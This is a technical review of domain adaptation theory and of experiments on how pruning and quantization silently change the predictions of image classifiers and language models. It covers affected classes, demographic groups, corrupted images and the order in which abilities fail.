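An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example. Label 1 applies to 50% of source items and 90% of target items, and nothing else differs, so a classifier trained only on the source would also work on the target. Suppose an aligned network makes no errors on the source. It then assigns label 1 to 50% of source items and, because it is aligned, to 50% of target items. It must therefore misclassify at least 40% of target items, so its accuracy on the target is at most 60%. The appendix gives a limit of 20%, but that does not follow from its premises.

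For these frequencies, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives a lower limit of only about 7% on the combined error, whereas the counting argument gives 40%. The formula is looser still in their own one-dimensional example, where both labels have a frequency of 50% in each domain. It gives a lower limit of zero, although the errors sum to 100%. Equal class frequencies therefore do not prove that an alignment is safe.

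Experiments on digit images fit the theory. When Zhao and colleagues aligned digit datasets with different label frequencies, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. So a developer who tracked only source accuracy would have continued training.

### Lost information and domains that do not overlap

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace such failures to lost information. In the one-dimensional example, the transformation erased the difference between −0.8 and 1.2, which the classifier needed. Johansson and colleagues also show that classifying from a representation instead of the raw inputs can never increase the domain distance or reduce λ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers often treat λ as a constant, although it depends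 on the representation being trained. According to *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020), nobody can guarantee in practice that the gain from alignment exceeds the loss from a higher λ.

A second example from Johansson and colleagues shows that the problem remains even when a perfect aligned representation exists. Each input has two features between −1 and 1, and the correct label is 1 whenever the second feature is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. A network that uses only the second feature labels every item correctly in both domains. A network that uses only the first, answering 1 when it is negative, also labels every source item correctly but gets every target item wrong. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so the two networks match on domain distance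 as well as source error.

The source domain contains no inputs whose features have the same sign, so the training data doesn't determine how to classify them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show that a lack of overlap can make adaptation fail even when the domains look almost identical. They alternate source and target points along a line, label every source point 0 and every target point 1, and use classifiers that output 1 up to some threshold and 0 after it. With 100 points in each domain, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one percentage point, so the domain distance is 1%. The best classifier for the source outputs 0 on all source points and is wrong on at least 99% of target points.

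No input in this example has two conflicting labels, so the example satisfies the covariate shift assumption that the same input has the same label probabilities in both domains. The paper proves that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift if only the domain distance or only λ is small.

These results show that failure is possible, but not that it is usual. One common benchmark moves from plain handwritten digits to digits laid over colour photographs, and the two sets of images do not overlap. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier networks trained only on the plain digits reached over 55% accuracy on the new ones, and that adaptation with unlabelled images raised this to over 80%. Networks trained with labels for the new images reached over 95%.

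### Estimating target error without labels

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same, no statistic computed from the inputs can reveal it. Suppose a hospital lowers the size at which it counts a lung nodule as suspicious. The scans, the network's answers and its confidence all stay the same, but more of the answers are now wrong. When the study simulated changes to the labelling rule alone, all of its label-free indicators stayed at exactly zero.

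Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore need assumptions. The most common one, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. *ALSA* (2025) proposes such a method but acknowledges that none is reliable under arbitrary shifts.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method for estimating a network's error rate. Older methods rely on the tested network's own confidence, or on agreement between predictions, which can rise even while the predictions are consistently wrong. FRAP blends the network's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, and measures how well the network agrees with the blend. Across 18 image datasets, its estimates were off by 6.53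 percentage points on average, against 6.72 for the next-best method.

A small labelled sample can do as well. If a network is right on half of the target items, its accuracy measured on 40 randomly chosen items is off by about 6.3 percentage points on average, and on 100 items by about 4. The average error is smaller at higher accuracies.

Other methods aim to give an upper bound on the target error instead of an estimate. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the tested network on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the critic can't disagree much with the network, its target error is probably low too. Mishra and Liu tighten the bound by no longer rewarding disagreement where the domains overlap. Their bound requires the critic to disagree with the network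 at least as much as the true labels do, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the result depends heavily on estimating that disagreement well. Mishra and Liu also assume that both domains share one labelling rule and that λ is zero.

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the method's estimate of the target error depends on the critic's inputs. A critic that receives the raw inputs can agree with the network on the whole source domain and disagree on the whole target domain, so the method correctly gives a possible error of up to 100%. But a critic that receives the aligned representation cannot separate the domains, and the method then certifies a target error of zero.

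Another approach is testable learning, which *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends to neural networks. The training algorithm either rejects the task because the inputs have shifted too far or returns a classifier with a proof that its target error is nearly optimal. In the standard version that Stavropoulos describes, "nearly optimal" means that the error is at most the sum of λ, the best achievable source error and a small tolerance. The algorithm must also accept whenever the source and target input distributions are identical. It would therefore have to accept the aligned representation in Zhao and colleagues' example, where λ is 1 and the guarantee would allow any error rate.

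### What restores a guarantee

Covariate shift and overlap are together sufficient assumptions for estimating the target error from source examples. Overlap means that every kind of target input also occurs in the source with at least some minimum frequency. The developer can then weight the source examples to imitate the target and use the weighted source error as the estimate. If night photographs make up 10% of the source and 60% of the target, each one counts six times, and each day photograph counts 0.44 times. The estimate becomes unstable when a few source examples carry most of the weight. Johansson and colleagues extend the idea to learned representations, but their bound contains an extra term for lost information. The developer can't observe this term, though it is zero if the representation is reversible.

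Another possible assumption is label shift, where class frequencies differ between domains but each class looks the same in both. This holds in the 50% and 90% example, where a method that doesn't force the representations to match can succeed. Bouvier and colleagues relax the alignment by weighting the source representations so that class frequencies can differ. But their method still requires the labels to depend on the representation in the same way in both domains, and they check this using the network's own predictions in place of the missing target labels.

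Domain adaptation can be impractical even under very strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of examples needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, which are cheap to collect.

Labelled target items remove the need to assume any relation between the domains, provided they are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one such item would expose the failure. The labels can also improve training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed classifiers that minimise a mixture with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The mixture differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the unknown λ matters less as α rises. However, raising α also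 increases the random error from the small target sample.

A small random sample measures average accuracy, but it may contain almost no members of a rare class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculated how many labels it takes to check every class. They studied classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must contain the right label for, say, 90% of the items in each class. Without assumptions linking the domains, a developer cannot work out how large the sets must be, even from unlimited unlabelled target inputs. With ten classes and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled target items per class before it can set any useful threshold. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. If a class makes up 1% of the target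 data, a developer who labels items at random must label about 5,700 to find 57 of its members.

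## Experiments on compressed image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough to train many times, which makes controlled experiments on compression practical. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a common classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks that start from different random weights disagree on some images even without compression, so the team trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the groups. For pruning, the team gradually removed 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights by magnitude during training. Quantization came after training.

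### Affected classes and images

For each class, Hooker and colleagues subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They compared these differences between the 30 compressed and 30 uncompressed networks using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread within each group would explain. They counted a class as affected if a gap at least that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

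They also looked for pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs), images for which the most common answer among the compressed networks differs from the most common answer among the uncompressed ones.

| Setting | Accuracy | Affected classes | PIEs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No compression | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
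| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point (float16) | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.81 percentage points, but the change in 170 classes differed from the average. Some of these classes gained relative to the average, though the typical relative loss was much larger than the typical relative gain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning never affected more than two classes.

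PIEs are hard to classify, even for an unpruned network. At 90% sparsity, they made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. An unpruned network classified 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images to 85 volunteers, who did not know which ones were PIEs.

| Volunteers' description | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---:|---:|
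| Label wrong or impossible to confirm | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the image | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

One would expect small margins on these kinds of image. A network may give "canoe" and "paddle" nearly equal scores on a photograph that shows both. The definition of a PIE does not depend on the correct label, so it also covers images that the pruned networks classify better.

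### Chance and the choice of comparison

If compression had no effect and the two groups of networks were independent, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. Hooker and colleagues mention no correction for this. Float16 barely alters a network, and its 58 affected classes are close to the number expected by chance. The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are only slightly above that number. The counts for heavier pruning are much too high to be due to chance, and those for 8-bit storage are also well above 50. Subtracting 50 leaves about 120 classes for 50% pruning and 70 for fixed-point quantization.

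The PIE counts have a background level too. Float16 produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning at 30% did. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate group of networks for each compression method, so most of these PIEs probably reflect the different random starts. Where the vote among 30 networks is close, another 30 may well give a different result. Float16 thus serves as a null comparison, because the change to it should not matter. Pruning at 50% produced only 174 more PIEs than float16, while pruning at 90% produced about 3,100 more.

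The definition of an unaffected class is also inconsistent. The stated hypothesis is that a class's accuracy falls in proportion to overall accuracy, but the test checks whether it falls by the same number of percentage points. At 90% sparsity, a class that starts at 40% should drop to 37.9% under the first rule and to 35.9% under the second. Some of the 637 classes may therefore count as affected only because the test uses the second rule. The two rules differ much less at 50% sparsity.

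A more basic limitation is that the networks were pruned during training, so they have no finished, unpruned originals to be compared with. The experiment therefore measures how training with pruning changes networks on average, not which decisions flip when a developer compresses a particular model. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) points out that the procedure also let removed weights recover and that its standard implementation leaves the first layer unpruned. The same paper studied small networks that detect attacks on connected devices, and found that most of the damage to particular classes came from a recipe that prunes each layer separately. Changing the recipe removed that part of the damage.

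In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) compared individual predictions before and after pruning and quantizing three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, yet up to 7.5% of the predictions changed, and accuracy on a single class changed by up to 15 percentage points. They found no pattern in which classes were affected. They excluded about half of the 4-bit copies because these failed badly enough for an ordinary accuracy test to catch.

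### Age and gender in photographs of faces

A test set can also be divided by attributes other than class. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, to classify people in photographs as blond or not blond. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes, including gender and age. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%.

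Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The paper gives the error rates after pruning as relative changes, which correspond to these values:

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people labelled non-blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |

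Hooker and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where the error rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, and conclude from it that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups. But the overall error rate rose by almost the same proportion for both, 24.5% and 24.7%, and by more percentage points for women.

Their explanation, that blond men are rare in the training data, also fits the middle row poorly, because that row covers men who are not blond, and the data contain many of them. If rarity were the cause, the network should above all miss more blond men. Yet the rate of missed blonds rose by only 8% for men, against 40% for women. The difference between older and younger men is clearer. The overall error rate rose by 49% for older men, from 2.50% to 3.73%, and by 8% for younger men.

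In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) also studied CelebA, but with a different pruning procedure. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, rather than the same share from each layer, and trained for longer. Most of their networks predicted all 40 attributes at once. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.1% at 99.5% sparsity.

Their main measure was bias amplification, the degree to which a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group. If 60% of the people with an attribute are men, but 65% of the people to whom the network assigns it are men, the bias amplification is 0.05.

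In networks that predicted all the attributes together, bias amplification stayed nearly level up to 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more steeply beyond that. In networks trained on a single attribute, bias amplification by gender for the attribute "oval face" was already 0.15 before any pruning, compared with 0.04 in the joint networks, and pruning hardly changed it. So a developer who looked only at the increase caused by pruning might prefer the network that was more biased to begin with.

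Part of the increase arose because heavily pruned joint networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute too seldom. They predicted it 0.90 times as often as it occurred without pruning, but only 0.81 times as often at 99.5% sparsity. When Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the decision threshold for each attribute, bias amplification almost disappeared at sparsities up to 90%.

The original model's outputs also helped predict problems after pruning. The attributes with the most bias amplification before pruning tended to have the most at the highest sparsities, and answers changed mostly on images where the original's predictions were uncertain. In a simulation at 99.5% sparsity, correcting the 5% of answers for which the original's predictions were least certain cut average bias amplification by 23%.

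These findings are based on a different measure from the earlier CelebA study, so they do not directly contradict it. Bias amplification compares totals, so opposite errors within a group can cancel out, just as opposite flips cancel out in average accuracy.

### Rare diseases and skin images

In medical data, some diseases have hundreds of times more examples than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays with 20 possible labels and photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. The most common X-ray label applied to 44,625 training images and the rarest to 88. On each dataset, they tested two network designs and four pruning methods at sparsities up to 95%, with three training runs per setting. Holste and colleagues had already found in 2023 that pruning harms performance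 more on rare diseases, but they tested only one pruning method.

Khalid and colleagues scored each class by average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with a disease above images without it. Under all four methods, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their score at a lower sparsity than more common classes did, and had lost more by 95% sparsity, though there were exceptions.

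The first of these results may partly reflect noise. The rarest X-ray label has only 55 positive images in the test set, so its score fluctuates more and may, by chance, drop by a fifth earlier. The comparison at a fixed 95% sparsity avoids this problem, but the average score had usually fallen at that sparsity too, so the damage would not have gone unnoticed.

The methods did very different amounts of damage. Magnitude pruning kept scores close to the original at low and moderate sparsity, but scores collapsed at higher sparsity. They declined more gradually with SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss. However, Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned the SNIP networks after pruning but not the magnitude-pruned ones, so the extra training may explain SNIP's advantage. Heat maps that mark the parts of an image behind a prediction also degraded at high sparsity under magnitude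 pruning, but not consistently more for rare diseases.

For quantization, Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, give group results on two sets of skin images. One has labels for skin type and the other, ISIC 2019, for the patient's sex, which may be female, male or unknown. Plain 8-bit rounding left average and worst-group accuracy within about a point of the original in every reported case. Plain 4-bit rounding was much less reliable:

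| Network and dataset | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, 4-bit | Gap between groups, original | Gap between groups, 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-Tiny, ISIC | 81.3% | 81.4% | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| TinyViT, ISIC | 84.8% | 53.3% | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| ResNet50, ISIC | 76.8% | 57.8% | 2.7 | 13.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny, skin type | 53.0% | 45.5% | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| TinyViT, skin type | 56.3% | 3.0% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
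| ResNet18, skin type | 50.6% | 23.4% | 12.9 | 8.9 |

Only the first row shows a silent change, with average accuracy rising by 0.1 points while accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 81.0% to 79.1%. The other five networks lost so much accuracy that any test would have revealed it. The accuracy gap between groups is a poor measure on its own. TinyViT's gap on skin types shrank from 12.6 to 1.9 points because the network failed for everyone.

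Developers can also take groups into account while compressing. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) describes several such methods, including FairGRAPE, which scores each weight's importance for each group and is designed to preserve the balance between groups. FairQuant uses similar scores to assign more bits to some weights than others. With an average of about 5 bits per weight and ten more rounds of training, it raised DeiT-Tiny's worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 82.9%, with a gap of 2.4 points. The gain over plain rounding comes from both the extra training and the way bits are assigned.

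### Corrupted and shifted images

A compressed network that matches the original on clean photographs may still do worse on noisy or foggy ones. Hooker and colleagues found large losses on corrupted images in their pruned ImageNet networks. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on images with impulse noise (stray light and dark pixels) was 25.29%, compared with 42.23% without pruning. On images with altered brightness, it was 64.12%, compared with 69.49%. However, the pruned networks had also lost about four points on clean images.

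For a fairer comparison, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, repeatedly pruned and retrained a trained network, so each result was a modified copy of a known original. These copies used much the same parts of an image as the original and agreed with it more often than a separately trained network did.

For each kind of test data, they measured the prune potential, the highest sparsity at which the copy's error rate is at most 0.5 points above the original's. With magnitude pruning, they obtained these values for clean images and for images with moderate blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions:

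| Network | Training data | Prune potential, clean images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |

A developer who pruned ResNet18 to 80% would see almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, but the pruned copy would probably do worse than the original on many corrupted ones. Testing on clean images doesn't show how large this risk is. VGG16 and WRN16-8 can be pruned equally far before they noticeably lose accuracy on clean images, but their limits on corrupted images are very different. ResNet20 could hardly be pruned at all before it did worse on some kinds of noise. The additional loss was moderate, though. Pruning raised ResNet20's error rate by up to about two percentage points more on corrupted images than on clean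 ones, or three when whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern) were removed.

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They pruned trained CIFAR-10 networks by up to 70%, fine-tuned them and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy on the corrupted images stayed level or improved in five of six combinations of network and pruning method. In the sixth, accuracy fell when a ResNet-164 had lost more than about 60% of its channels (sets of values passed between layers).

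The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mitra and colleagues stopped at 70%, below the 80.9% limit that Liebenwein and colleagues found for VGG16 on corrupted images. They also averaged over all kinds of corruption, so gains on blurred images could hide losses on noisy ones.

Compression methods may also differ in how well they cope with a change of domain. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a new, smaller network to imitate a larger one. They used pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Each network learned from one source and took its test on the other two. The table gives averages over all the combinations:

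| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy, source domain | Accuracy, target domains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.2 | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 11.2 | 91.0% | 68.8% |

Pruning half of ResNet-50 lowered its score by 3.3 points on the source domain and 14.8 on the target domains. Quantization did far less damage. Five networks trained on the Amazon pictures and stored in 8 bits lost an average of 1.5 points on the source domain and 1.2 on the target domains. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend 8-bit quantization wherever a fourfold reduction in size is enough.

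Their evidence against pruning is weaker. They describe retraining the pruned networks from scratch on the source domain, while the other networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Some of the 14.8 points may therefore come from losing that earlier training. The distilled ResNet-18 did no better on the target domains than an ordinary ResNet-18.

The good result for 8-bit storage does not hold for every quantized network. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that quantized vision networks for robots became less robust to shifted images even where they stayed accurate on clean images. It proposes a correction that leaves the quantized weights unchanged.

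Retraining on corrupted data can prevent much of the loss. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the training images, pruning could remove about 85% of ResNet20's weights, the same as on clean images, though the limit remained much lower for some new corruptions. The new corruptions also resembled those used in training. Liebenwein and colleagues advise pruning fully only if training can cover every expected shift, and not pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

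*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports the value of such retraining. It tested networks that find cars, pedestrians and other road users in laser scans. After compression and retraining for robustness, the networks detected objects in corrupted scans better than the originals in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, network and object class. Full-size networks given the same retraining scored within 0.74 points of the compressed ones, so the improvement came from the retraining, not the compression.

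## Experiments on what compressed language models get wrong

A language model recalls facts, solves mathematical problems, writes code and answers in dozens of languages. Compression can damage some of these abilities far more than others.

### Flips behind level accuracy

Dutta and colleagues, who introduced the flip rate for language models, quantized five chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights in six ways. In most cases accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's, but many individual answers changed. On MMLU, the results for the five models fell in these ranges:

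| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips between right and wrong | All changed answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 to +0.15 | 0.3–1.4% | 0.4–2.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −1.0 to −0.2 | 4.1–7.7% | 5.8–11.9% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −2.1 to −0.8 | 5.7–10.9% | 8.1–16.6% |

The 8-bit GPTQ copies serve as a control, and their low flip counts show that the flips at 4 bits are not background noise. For bitsandbytes, a widely used software library, the paper reports a range of 8–16%, which counts all changed answers.

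A compressed model gains nearly as many correct answers as it loses because the original model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more easily. Of every 1,000 MMLU questions, Llama-2-70B got 632 right, and its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy got 32 of those wrong. The copy also changed its answer to 49 of the 368 questions that the original got wrong, and about half of the new answers were right.

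Flips were more common on GSM8K word problems, where the model has to write out a solution. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues give no null comparison for this test.

GPT-4 also graded the models' free conversation on a ten-point scale. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy scored 7.02, and its 8-bit GPTQ copy scored 7.23. The 8-bit copy had almost no flips on MMLU, so about half of the 4-bit copy's drop may be noise in the grading.

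Rababah and colleagues tested four models quantized to precisions from 8 bits down to 2. They measured correctness agreement, the share of items that the original and the quantized model both get right. If the two accuracies are A and B and the agreement is C, the flip rate, or the share of items that only one of the two gets right, is A + B − 2C. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 80.8%, its 6-bit version scored 71.0%, and the agreement was 68.2%, so the flip rate was 15.4%. Rababah and colleagues report 31.8% because they also count the items that both models got wrong.

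Even the lower figure is doubtful, because most of the difference from the original model had already appeared at 8 bits. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits and then only to 62.0% in the newer 4-bit format, while Vicuna-7B gained 10.5 points at 8 bits. Since 8-bit storage changed almost nothing in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, the original models were probably tested with different software or prompts. Comparing the compressed versions with each other avoids this problem. From 8 to 4 bits, accuracy on ARC changed by less than one point in every model, and at 2 bits it was 1.4 to 8.6 points below the 8-bit score.

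### The order in which abilities fail

A developer cannot learn from a flip rate which abilities a copy has lost. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods: Wanda, GPTQ and SparseGPT, which prunes weights and adjusts the rest to compensate.

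Each model did 16 short-answer tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capitals and answering MMLU questions. Every task came in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the answer alone, writing it inside a template in JSON (a structured data format), and writing it twice with a comma in between. Wang and Bagci recorded predictions and thresholds for success before each test, though several later tests reused existing outputs.

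They first removed the effect of guessing. If κ is the accuracy of pure guessing, a(0) the original's accuracy and a(d) the accuracy at damage level d, the share of ability that remains is

c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ).

They then fitted the formula

c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d)).

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks. The fragility exponent n is specific to one task in one format and is the same at every damage level. If a model drops from 85% to 55% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, it keeps (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5 of its ability. At the same damage level, a task with twice the exponent keeps 0.5² = 0.25, so a four-option test that also started at 85% falls to 40%. Under this formula, stronger damage makes every task worse but never changes which tasks keep more of their ability.

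To compare the order in which tasks were damaged, Wang and Bagci split the logarithm of each exponent into a task part and a format part, and correlated the task parts. Within a model, the median correlation was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. So methods that carefully select what to remove still damage the tasks in nearly the same order as random noise. A few extreme tasks contribute to this agreement, but without the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation between compression and random damage was still 0.73, far above what shuffled task labels produced.

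Three properties predicted the order:

- **Margin.** Tasks with smaller margins in the original failed earlier, as the margin model suggests. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks and was a better predictor than the original's accuracy in six of seven models. In an exploratory fit, doubling a task's margin cut its exponent to about a quarter, although the slope varied widely between models.
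- **Rarity of the answer.** Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Among facts the original got right, those with rarer answers failed first, with a median correlation of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. For codes that the model only had to look up in the prompt, it was 0.08. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one.
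- **Answer format.** Under compression, the exponent for writing an answer was 1.4 times that for choosing it. It was 2.1 times as large for the JSON template and 6.5 times for writing the answer twice. Much of this came from broken templates. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format violated the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer.

The difference between choosing an answer and writing one depends partly on the correction for guessing. When Wang and Bagci set the guessing level to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven the test required.

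Wang and Bagci also used the exponents, measured under random damage, to predict how accurate a compressed copy would be. They tested each copy on four tasks to estimate h, then predicted its accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, or 12 to 13 with exponents from other model families. Assuming that every task loses the same share of its ability gave an error of 20 to 21 points.

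The forecast missed its preregistered target of 10 points, and its error was too large to show whether a copy is fit for use. Many of the copies were also so badly damaged that an ordinary test would have caught the loss. The results at mild compression are more relevant to silent changes. Where models kept at least 85% of their ability, the exponents still ranked the losses moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. No label-free signal, including KL divergence from the original, reliably predicted the loss in a new model.

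Two other predictions failed. Within each model, GPTQ harmed abilities in an order that matched random damage, but that order hardly agreed between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, against 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT, though the GPTQ figure is based on only six pairs of models. A developer therefore cannot assume that GPTQ will harm a new model's abilities in the same order as another's.

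The order also did not hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested written-out mathematics, code, instruction following and function calls in four models. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position under noise and under Wanda, fewer than the 12 needed to pass the test. Mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

### Knowledge or reasoning first

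Earlier studies disagree about which abilities compression harms first. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that models keep most of their factual knowledge while reasoning degrades. Wang and Bagci cite Jaiswal and colleagues, who found that pruning harms the recall of facts before it harms tasks whose answers are in the prompt. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that compression harms knowledge about obscure subjects less than knowledge about popular ones.

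Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. When von Rad and colleagues removed half of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, it kept on average 84% of its knowledge scores and 40% of its reasoning scores. These percentages divide one raw score by another, so a model that only guesses on a multiple-choice test still appears to keep much of its ability. The last column below subtracts the 25% that guessing earns on a test with four options:

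| Test | Original | Pruned | Share of raw score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU, four options | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | 0% |
| GSM8K, written solution | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500, written solution | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% | 25% |

The correction narrows the gap between MMLU and GSM8K from 41 points to 18. It also shows that the pruned model did no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, although von Rad and colleagues remark on how well scores on this reasoning test held up. The original model was only eight points above guessing, so the test could detect only a small loss.

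Guessing cannot explain every case. With 4-bit AWQ, the same model's MMLU score was almost unchanged at 61.2%, but its MATH-500 score fell from 30.2% to 22.0%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this loss.

The remaining difference may be partly due to format, because MMLU is multiple choice and MATH-500 requires a written solution. Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 published studies and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format.

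Compression can damage multi-step arithmetic before knowledge, although published comparisons often exaggerate the gap. In at least one case, the gap remained even when the model wrote out its reasoning on the knowledge test. Gromov and colleagues removed 20% of a model's layers, and its score on GSM8K, which tests multi-step arithmetic, fell from 50.0% to 10.6%, while its score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, held up.

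Wang and Bagci also offer an explanation for the result on obscure subjects. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by how popular their subjects were. In Wang and Bagci's data on capitals, the frequency of the country made no difference once they held the frequency of the capital constant. They did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of question format by asking Qwen3-8B the same questions in different ways. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages, before and after Wanda removed half of the model's weights. When the model chose among four answers, pruning lowered its accuracy only from 90.0% to 86.8%. However, for about 28% of the questions that the original model got right both by choosing and by writing the answer, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it.

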